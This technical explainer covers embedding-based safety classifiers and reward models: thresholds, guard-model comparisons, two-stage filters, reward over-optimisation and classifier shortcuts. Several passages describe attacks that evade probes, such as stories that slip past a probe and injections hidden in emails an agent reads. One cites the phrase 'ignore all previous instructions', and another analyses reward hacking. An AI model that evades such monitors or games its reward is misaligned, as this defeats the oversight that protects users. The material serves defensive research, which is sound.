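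The simplest way to set a threshold is to choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 1%. The developer scores a set of harmless messages and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them reach. With 3,000 messages, the true false alarm rate would probably lie between 0.7% and 1.4%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues used a rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

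If the scores are well-calibrated probabilities, a developer can also work from the cost of each error. Flagging a message is worthwhile when its probability p satisfies

p ≥ F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. But probabilities learned on ToxicChat assume that 7.1% of messages are toxic. If the true share is 0.1% and nothing else differs, a score of 0.9 really means a probability of about 11%.

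Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. Because the weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, a single missed attack can count for more than a single false alarm despite its lower weight. For example, with one dataset of ordinary traffic and one of attacks, if attacks made up 0.1% of real use, these weights would treat a missed attack as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

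Researchers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on validation data, or leave it at 0.5. Either may be fine for a benchmark. For live traffic, the threshold with the highest F1 may not fit, because it suits the validation set's share of toxic messages, and how well 0.5 works depends on how the developer weighted the classes.

A measured false-positive rate also applies only to similar traffic. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The probe flagged 5.4% of harmless new conversations from the same mix of sources, but the rate was 2.5% for synthetic conversations, 6.9% for deployment data and 19% for a small sample from the security company Gray Swan. On a separate set of ordinary coding sessions, it was 0.56%. A developer should therefore measure the rate again on live traffic, and after any change to the language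 model, which can shift all the scores.

AUROC can be a poor guide when choosing a classifier for a strict threshold, because most of the area under the curve comes from false-positive rates that no operator would accept. On CyberSecEval, the Beam probe had the highest AUROC (0.962), but all three language models that Alfano and colleagues prompted as classifiers did better at false-positive rates below 10%.

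### Accuracy and cost compared with guard models

On ToxicChat, a fully trained guard model is more accurate than a simple probe. The simplest pooled probe from Meyoyan and Del Corro reached an F1 of 73.5, while LR-Guard, the guard model from Islam and colleagues, reached 83.7 after training on ToxicChat. ToxicChat-T5-Large, a much smaller model also trained on ToxicChat, scored 82.2. When trained on other data, LR-Guard scored only about 70, so a probe trained on matching data can beat a guard model that wasn't.

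Islam and colleagues report an F1 of 61.41 for OpenAI's Moderation API. In 2023, Lin and colleagues measured its recall at 11.7%, which would limit F1 to about 21 even with no false alarms. The newer score must therefore come from a later version of the service, a lower threshold or different test messages.

Guard models don't have to be large. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained LeanGuard, a text encoder with 395 million parameters, on 127,465 examples. Its F1 averaged 82.90 across the tasks of detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. GuardReasoner-1B, which writes out its reasoning before each verdict, scored 82.05 and needed about 100 times as much computation. To test whether reasoning helps, Na trained the same Llama model both ways, and it scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Corrupting 30% of the training labels lowered LeanGuard's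 F1 by only about 2.5 points.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items, while the reasoning guard caught only 10.1%. Na attributes the difference to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so rank borderline items poorly. Despite its good F1, LeanGuard still missed more than half of the harmful items at that false-positive rate. A developer choosing a guard model should ask for recall at the false-positive rate they intend to use.

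In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built an even smaller encoder, with 300 million parameters. It averaged an F1 of 87.7 on harmful prompts and 82.7 on harmful responses, while the best of six guard models with 7 to 27 billion parameters reached 89.4 and 84.1. On short texts it took 26 milliseconds, against 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B. Zaratiana and colleagues did not test it on ToxicChat. They kept the threshold at 0.5 but also flagged any text to which the model assigned a type of harm. This extra rule raised F1 from 95.8 to 99.0 on HarmBench, a set of attack prompts, but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Lowering the threshold might have a similar effect.

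LeanGuard and GLiGuard are not embedding classifiers, because training changed their encoders. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic made the most direct comparison between probes and separate models in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained several detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought help with biological weapons. Some detectors were probes on a large Claude model, and others were separate, smaller Claude models. They also tried retraining only the large model's last layer as a classifier, leaving the chatbot unchanged.

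| Detector | Extra computation | Detection at low false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than a separate model costing 25% |

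Each detector's computation is given as a share of the chatbot's own. The figures for the moving-average and averaging probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design secret. Retraining up to 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. The retrained layer seems to offer the best performance for the computation it uses, though it takes more work to build than a probe. The study's main weakness is that nobody attacked these detectors directly. Some of the test prompts came from people trying to get past other classifiers, but an attacker who targets a probe might find weaknesses that those prompts don't reveal.

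The two newer production studies compare probes with language models that were prompted but not trained for the task. Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the cheaper Flash Lite, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Alfano and colleagues report a stronger result for their probe, which found 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3. However, the probe was trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, which gave it an advantage. On single requests from CyberSecEval, with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate on validation data, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and wrongly flagged 0.13%.

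A probe also slows the system more than its added computation alone would, because the system must wait for the score before releasing each token. With 64 simultaneous users, running the Beam probe on the same four processors as the model cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per processor was about 20% lower than without a probe. Sharing processors therefore makes better use of the hardware if users can accept the delay.

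### Two-stage designs

When a probe screens every message and passes only the doubtful ones to a larger model, the average cost per message is

cost of the probe + (share of messages passed on) × (cost of the second classifier)

In the example of 10,000 chats, ten of them toxic, a probe with a lower threshold might catch 90% of the toxic chats and flag 5% of the harmless ones. It would then pass nine toxic and about 500 harmless chats to the second classifier. If that classifier catches 90% of the toxic chats it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones, the system ends with about eight hits and five false alarms, instead of seven hits and 100 false alarms. If the probe adds 0.1% to the chatbot's computation and running the second classifier on every chat would add 25%, the combined system adds about 1.4%.

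The example is optimistic because it assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. The harmless chats that reach the second classifier are the most suspicious-looking, so it will probably flag more than 1% of them. The design works better when the classifiers' mistakes overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more with each other than with a probe's scores. A probe therefore works well alongside a guard model, even when the probe is slightly less accurate.

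Their first two-stage system used a small language model for screening. It passed on about 10% of traffic, and the screening alone accounted for some 77% of the total cost. Replacing the small model with a linear probe made the system about eight times cheaper. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combined both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

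The complete system used about one-fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that reads every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues ran it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month and measured a flag rate of 0.05%.

People paid to attack the new system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against Anthropic's previous system. That is a lower rate, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, attackers would find 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence that the new system uses much less compute is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break.

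Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their system accepts prompts that a probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash, although their margins of uncertainty overlap. Outside live filtering, OpenAI similarly combines logistic classifiers on embeddings with reasoning models to find conversations worth using in safety evaluations.

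The second classifier doesn't check messages that the first one lets through, so an attacker only has to fool the probe. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite attacks as stories, their chosen Gemini probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Sending a random sample of low-scoring messages to the second classifier as well would help a developer notice such attacks, though the extra computation would grow in proportion to the sample.

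## Training a reward model on embeddings

A reward model has to produce scores, but preference data only records which of two responses someone preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, relates the two responses' scores to the probability that someone prefers one to the other.

### From preferences to scores

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts by giving each response a hidden strength s, which is a positive number. A judge prefers response a to response b with probability

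P(a beats b) = s_a / (s_a + s_b)

so a response with three times the strength of another wins three times out of four. Now write each strength as s = exp(r), where the reward r can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_a) gives

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

This is the logistic function again, applied to the difference between two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

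The formula assumes that all responses to a prompt lie on a single scale of quality and that judges differ only by chance. If half the users want short answers and half want long ones, it can at best give both kinds the same reward.

Training minimises −log P, averaged over the pairs, where P is the model's probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and approaches zero as the chosen response's reward increases relative to the rejected one's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the gradient of each pair's loss with respect to the difference in rewards has size 1 − P, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it.

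Chatbot leaderboards use the same formula to estimate a single strength score for each chatbot. A reward model must score responses that nobody has compared, so it has to compute the reward from the text. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) draws this distinction and proves that a neural network with embeddings as input can learn the preference probabilities accurately, provided the true reward function is regular enough.

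### A linear reward

The simplest function is linear: r = w·x, where x is the embedding of the prompt and response together. The difference between two rewards is then

r_a − r_b = w·x_a − w·x_b = w·(x_a − x_b)

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives logistic regression with the difference of the two embeddings as its input and no constant term. A developer can therefore train a linear reward model with the same software used for a toxicity classifier.

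Suppose the weights are (1.0, 0.5), response a has the embedding (1.2, 0.4) and response b has (0.6, 0.8). The rewards are 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so the predicted chance that a person prefers a is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or 60%. Applying the weights to the difference of the embeddings, (0.6, −0.4), gives the same reward difference, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

If the person preferred a, the training step moves the weights along that difference, scaled by 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. With a step size of 1, the weights become about (1.24, 0.34), and the predicted chance rises to 65%.

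Anything added equally to both embeddings cancels. Adding (3, 1) to each response's embedding would raise both rewards by 3.5 and leave the 60% unchanged. Much of what an embedding contains about the prompt, such as its topic or language, probably cancels at least partly. Differences between the responses, such as length and style, do not cancel, so the model can still learn to reward length or style in itself.

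Because of this cancellation, training barely constrains how rewards compare between prompts. A reward of 1.4 on one prompt and 1.0 on another doesn't mean the first response is better. A developer who filters training data by reward should therefore compare responses to the same prompt instead of applying one cut-off across all prompts.

If the developer always subtracts the rejected embedding from the chosen one, every label is 1, and most logistic regression software cannot train on a single class. The developer can fix this by reversing the subtraction for a random half of the pairs and labelling those pairs 0. The developer should also leave out the constant term, since it could only represent a preference for whichever response comes first.

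### Frozen embeddings compared with full reward models

A conventional reward model also ends in a linear function. Developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with a linear map from the last token's vector to one number, and train the whole network on preference pairs. Training an embedding classifier leaves the vectors fixed, so the classifier can only reweight or recombine what the language model already computes.

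Sun and colleagues tested how large this drawback is. They took prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, 40,000 for each, and used Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B to generate ten responses to every prompt. They then used an existing "golden" reward model to label the better response in randomly selected pairs. The embeddings came from Gemma-2B and had 2,048 coordinates. They trained either a small three-layer neural network or LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on these embeddings. They didn't test a linear reward.

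| Reward model | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on embeddings | 8 seconds | – |
| Small neural network on embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| GPT-2, trained as a reward model | Over 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Gemma-2B, trained with a low-cost method | – | 79 minutes |

The times cover training on 10,000 examples and evaluating 4,000, but not computing the embeddings. The embeddings require no extra computation only when the chatbot is also the embedding model. Scoring a Llama response with Gemma-2B embeddings, for example, requires a separate pass through Gemma.

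The experiments varied the number of pairs from 500 to 10,000 and set the share of wrong labels at about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45%. If errors were equally likely on every pair, 10,000 pairs with 45% of the labels wrong would be about as informative as 100 correctly labelled pairs, and with 30% wrong, roughly 1,600. These equivalents are rough because Sun and colleagues made errors more likely when two responses were close in quality, as they are with human judges.

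The embedding models beat the trained GPT-2 in every setting. They did as well as the trained Gemma-2B or better when the labels were poor or few, and they matched it throughout on harmlessness. They fell behind it on helpfulness, and the gap grew as the labels became cleaner and more numerous. A possible explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that harmlessness depends mostly on things that any good language model represents clearly, such as whether a response refuses, whereas helpfulness depends on how well the details of an answer fit the question.

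The experiments' biggest limitation is the lack of human labels. Both the training labels and the test scores came from the golden reward model, so the results measure how well a small classifier can imitate another reward model. Human preferences vary between people and may be harder to predict from a fixed embedding.

Other evidence is mixed. In *OR Else* (2026), a network of about a million parameters on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B was trained on 8,000 human-style preference pairs but ranked only 60 to 61% of those same pairs correctly. The language model was small and compressed to 4-bit precision, and the classifier read only the last token, so any of these might explain the low accuracy. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) had much more success with SWIFT, a method in which one linear function scores each token and another sets how much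 that score counts. SWIFT outperformed full reward models even though it had less than 0.005% as many parameters. But it is based on the finding that embeddings carry a linear signal of whether a chain of reasoning is correct, which is a narrower question than what people prefer.

Frozen embeddings are a sensible choice when preference data is scarce or noisy, or when a developer wants to try many variants with little compute. If the developer has tens of thousands of clean helpfulness comparisons, training the whole model is probably worth the extra compute. Developers can also build rewards on sparse autoencoder features instead of the raw embedding, which a later section covers.

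### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, was the first widely used test for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, and measures how often a reward model scores the chosen response higher. The prompts cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Many came from tests that developers already used to evaluate chatbots, so a reward model could do well partly because its training data overlapped with those tests.

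RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues at the same institute, differs from the original in three main ways. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Most items have three wrong responses instead of one. It also adds tests of factual accuracy, of following exact instructions, and of questions with several right answers. Existing reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The last column below gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the 2025 results.

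| Domain | Prompts | What separates good responses from bad | Skywork score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Breaking a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | A wrong answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Complying or refusing when it shouldn't | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Drifting from the question | 98.4 |
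| Ties | 102 | A wrong answer among several right ones | 81.2 |

A typical Ties question asks for a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, training against the reward might teach a chatbot to always give the same right answer, such as "red".

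The overall score, 84.1 for Skywork, is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Because three of the domains have so few prompts, the overall score has a margin of error of about two points.

Scores are also lower with four responses than they would be with pairs. If a reward model beats each of the three wrong responses independently with probability q, it ranks the right one first with probability q³. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the benchmark into pairs, and the reward model RRM-32B scores 88.5% on that version. The formula then gives 0.885³, or about 69%, for the four-way version, which is close to RRM-32B's actual score of 70.1%.

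Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that second figure in *Skill-RM*, along with some of the best scores of 2026. They gave the language model Qwen3.5-27B a written evaluation procedure, plus checklists and tools it could consult when needed. It scored 85.0, up from 81.1 when simply prompted as a judge, and 86.0 with extra material for individual test items. Skywork, which uses far less compute and produces its score in one pass, is within the margin of error of both 85.0 and 86.0.

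Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, reached 85.8% with small commercial models by adding a one-sentence criterion for each domain and averaging eight scores per response. They left out the Ties domain and gave every prompt equal weight, so their result isn't directly comparable with the leaders' similar published scores. Calculated the same way, Skywork's published domain scores give about 89%.

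Averages also hide large differences between domains. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a judge with learned criteria that scores 81.9 on precise instruction following, where the paper measured Skywork at 64.1. On safety, the judge scores only 72.4, while Skywork, whose developers trained it on a dedicated safety dataset, scores 96.7. A developer should look first at the domain closest to the intended use.

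Sun and colleagues didn't test their embedding models on either benchmark, but some of Malik and colleagues' findings from training their own reward models probably apply to them. On maths, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat models built on Llama with ten times as many parameters, whatever the preference data. A classifier on fixed embeddings depends even more on its language model, so it makes sense to try several language models before collecting more preference pairs.

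### Selecting the best of several responses

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each additional response in best-of-N sampling adds less than the one before. If the true quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, a perfect judge would gain 1.0 standard deviations over a random pick with N = 4, 1.8 with N = 16 and 2.3 with N = 64. An imperfect reward model achieves only a fraction of this gain. In the simplest case, where its errors are also normally distributed, that fraction equals the correlation between its scores and true quality among responses to the same prompt.

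Benchmark accuracy predicts success at this task fairly well. Malik and colleagues had a chatbot write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, covering maths, coding, factual questions and instructions, and used 113 reward models to select among them. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. The models ranged from poor to excellent, so the correlation is less useful for choosing between two good ones.

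Correlation across a whole dataset can be a poor guide to how well a model picks the best response to a prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but choosing the top-scored response captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. Most of the agreement was about which prompts had good responses, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27.

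GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% on a matched set of pairs, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. A reward model on embeddings outputs a continuous number, so it almost never gives two responses the same score, but a small difference between scores may be noise.

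### Training a chatbot against the score

Benchmark scores are a much weaker guide to RLHF results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised the chatbot's average to around 60.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. They were built on a different version of Llama than the chatbot, or trained on a different kind of prompt than those used in RLHF. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a top reward model to one's own chatbot instead of downloading the model. An embedding classifier makes this easy, since it can use embeddings from a frozen copy of the chatbot that is about to be trained.

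*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench led to worse chatbots. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained multilingual chatbots with 17 reward models. Scores on a translated RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while scores on a benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. A benchmark can therefore predict the outcome of training when it resembles the chatbot's eventual task.

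*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that accuracy is a poor guide here partly because RLHF applies the reward model only to responses from the chatbot in training, which may look nothing like the benchmark's. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are. A reward model that ranks all the chatbot's responses correctly but gives them nearly the same score provides little to learn from.

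A reward model can also be right for the wrong reasons. Lai and colleagues compared two language models that explain their verdicts, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on three benchmarks. They used each to train a copy of the same chatbot. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B justified 37% of its correct verdicts with reasons that missed the difference between the responses, such as praising bullet points when the better response was the more sympathetic one, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. This is only one pair of models, and an embedding classifier gives no reasons to check in this way.

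### Over-optimisation

Reward hacking gets worse as a developer optimises harder against an imperfect reward model, because the model's mistakes account for more of the chosen responses' scores. The true quality of those responses first rises, then levels off, and may eventually fall. Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation, and it occurs in both best-of-N sampling and RLHF.

Measuring it takes a huge number of quality judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and tracked the gold score while optimising against the small ones. The horizontal axis is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the chatbot's original one. For best-of-N sampling, the usual formula is

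KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 0.6 for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.2 for N = 500. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and past that point further optimisation makes the responses worse. RLHF used up more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit found with one method doesn't transfer to the other.

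Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among responses, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a small shift in the distribution can't do much. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the model knows nothing about any others. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N grows with log N, a developer who doubles N needs about twice as many comparisons to support it.

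More data helps only a little. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the second limit by 27%. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, small reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The best achievable gold score closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the small benefit of each tenfold increase in data.

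These experiments trained whole language models, but the source of the mistakes can be described more exactly when rewards are linear. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes that true reward is linear in the embedding and attributes the reward model's errors to directions that its training data didn't cover. Suppose the earlier example has a third coordinate, on which training responses hardly ever differed, and noise has given it a weight of 0.2. For typical responses, whose values are within 0.5 of zero, this coordinate changes the reward by at most 0.1. But if one response in 500 has a value of 8, its reward rises by 1.6, enough to beat much better answers. Best-of-500 sampling would pick that response almost every time it appeared.

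Developers already penalize large weights to reduce overfitting, and this penalty helps here. It sets the weight to exactly zero in any direction in which paired responses never differed, because a nonzero weight there would increase the penalty without improving any prediction. Directions with a little noisy data remain a problem. A developer can also lower the reward of responses whose embeddings look unlike the training data, though this may reject some unusually good responses.

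Averaging several reward models is another defence, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) showed that it works for full language models. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with embeddings, averaging ten models at a time. They trained 12,000 models in less than a day on one machine without a graphics processor. Averaging clearly improved the results when labels were noisy, but helped less when only 5% were wrong. With penalised logistic regression, each of the ten models needs a different random sample of the pairs, because training on identical data would produce identical weights.

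No formula gives the right N for best-of-N sampling with a particular reward model, so a developer has to measure it. One way is to sample a few hundred responses to each of a hundred or more new prompts, use the reward model to pick the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and have people compare each pick with a random response. The largest N worth using is the one beyond which people's preference for the picks stops growing.

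## Shortcuts that mislead toxicity classifiers and reward models

A shortcut is a property that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. Training only lowers the loss on the training examples, so a classifier learns to use a shortcut as readily as a real sign of harm or quality. Suppose a word for a social group appears in 3% of toxic training messages and 0.5% of harmless ones, because people often use it in insults. If nothing else in the embedding carries the same information, logistic regression will in effect give the word a weight of about log 6, or 1.8. A harmless message that contains the word and would otherwise have a weighted sum of −1.5 then scores 0.57 instead of 0.18, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags it.

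Reward models pick up shortcuts in the same way. In the earlier example, the better response had a reward of 1.4 and the worse one 1.0, which gave a 60% chance that a person prefers the better one. If the model also has a length input with a weight of 0.4, and the worse response is two units longer, the worse response's reward rises to 1.8 and that chance falls to 40%. A mild imbalance in the training data can produce this weight. If people chose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 60% of the time when the lengths differed by one unit, Bradley-Terry training would learn a weight of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

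Testing on data from the same source as the training set can't expose a shortcut, because the shortcut predicts the test labels too. Penalising large weights doesn't solve the problem, and may even favour a shortcut that changes the embedding a lot, because the classifier then needs only a small weight to use it.

### Words that name social groups

Researchers first studied this problem in detail in toxicity classifiers for online comments. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) describes classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifiers gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man" because words like "gay" appeared disproportionately often in the toxic training comments.

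*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) tested two versions of Perspective on 77,000 template sentences containing 50 terms for identity groups. Half the sentences were clearly toxic and half clearly harmless, whichever group they mentioned. Among sentences about the same group, both versions ranked toxic ones above harmless ones fairly well. But the first version often scored harmless sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual" above toxic sentences about other groups. A fixed positive weight on a word would produce this pattern, since it raises the score of every sentence containing the word by the same amount. The later version, built with methods to reduce the bias, showed less of it but still had some.

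Frequent flags on texts that mention an identity group do not prove bias, since some of those texts may be toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found the word "gay" in 4.1% of the generated texts that Perspective scored above 0.5, compared with 0.7% of all generated texts. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged texts and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. For a language model trained on data filtered for toxicity, the word appeared in 30.2% of flagged texts, perhaps because the filtering had removed most other reasons for a flag.

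Recent language models still flag harmless statements about social groups. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked six of them to judge roughly 200 texts from each of seven benchmarks. Mistral-7B flagged 61% of the harmless statements from ToxiGen, Gemma-2-9B 33% and Qwen2.5-7B 12%. Mistral flagged a statement about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 1% of the harmless statements but missed 72% of the toxic ones, including a claim that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

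These figures don't show how much the group words themselves contribute. Mistral also flagged 65% of the harmless texts from Aegis, so it may flag too much in general. To isolate the effect of a word, a developer has to change only that word and score the text again. Hu tested prompted language models and guard models, not probes, so the size of this bias in embedding classifiers for chat remains unclear.

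### Alarming words in harmless questions

XSTest is a benchmark of harmless prompts that contain alarming words like "kill", together with similar prompts that really are unsafe. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The harmless prompts used in training came from general collections of instructions and questions, which probably contain few alarming words, so the probes had few examples from which to learn when those words are harmless.

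Prompted language models also flag harmless prompts, though less often. In Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-7B flagged 21% of the harmless XSTest prompts, Gemma-2-9B flagged 34% and Mistral-7B flagged 36%. All three flagged every unsafe prompt in the set.

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless prompts when Hu asked the models to answer (A) to flag a text and (B) to pass it. With the two letters swapped, it flagged only 33%, so alarming words were not the main reason for the high rate. One therefore cannot tell from a high false-positive rate which shortcut caused it.

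Guard models can also react to the subject of a message instead of its intent. In Zaratiana and colleagues' error analysis, GLiGuard sometimes flagged ordinary questions about family gatherings or romantic interest. It also flagged prompts that opened with a phrase like "ignore all previous instructions", even when the request that followed was harmless.

### Phrasing and format

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their probes depend on how a prompt is phrased. They had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had classified at least 98% of the original prompts correctly, but they classified only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions correctly. When GPT-4o then reworded these versions in a different style, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.

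The classifier relied heavily on phrasing. Prompts with certain phrasings were nearly always harmful in the training data, so a rule based on phrasing worked as well there as one based on harm. This reliance also causes classifiers to miss harmful prompts that are phrased in unfamiliar ways. Probes trained on one collection of harmful prompts caught at most 43% of those in two other collections, and in one case caught none.

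A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original test sets, mostly above 95%, so the sets were easy to separate without understanding the prompts. The probes may not have relied on the same words, however.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probes. They note that the same language models classify harmful and harmless prompts almost perfectly when asked directly, so the models must have information that the probes fail to use. But that comparison used the original prompts, so it doesn't show that the models would have done better than the probes on the harmless rewrites. The experiments also never trained the probes on harmless prompts with the same phrasing as the harmful ones.

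### Position and length

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) ran that kind of experiment on a related task in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the emails, files or web pages that an AI agent reads for its user. A probe can check the agent's embedding just after the agent has read something.

The usual test compares moments just after an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. The two groups also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic regression on seven numbers that describe only position and length, without using the language model. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

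They then built harmless cases to match each attack. A "clean twin" is the same moment in a conversation without the injection. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They added both to the training data, along with attacks written as plain text and other moments from clean conversations. The table shows how often the probes flagged each kind of case at a threshold of 0.5, as medians over six language models. "Familiar" applications are those that appeared in the training data, such as banking or email.

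| Case | Usual training, familiar | Matched training, familiar | Usual training, new | Matched training, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack (should be flagged) | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Part of the improvement came from a better-regularised classifier, which flagged 59% of clean twins in familiar applications even when trained on the old data. The rest came from the new examples, and each kind mostly corrected the shortcut it targeted. In a separate comparison, adding only twins cut the share of twins wrongly flagged from 57% to 22% but left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Adding only look-alikes left 12% of look-alikes and 37% of twins flagged.

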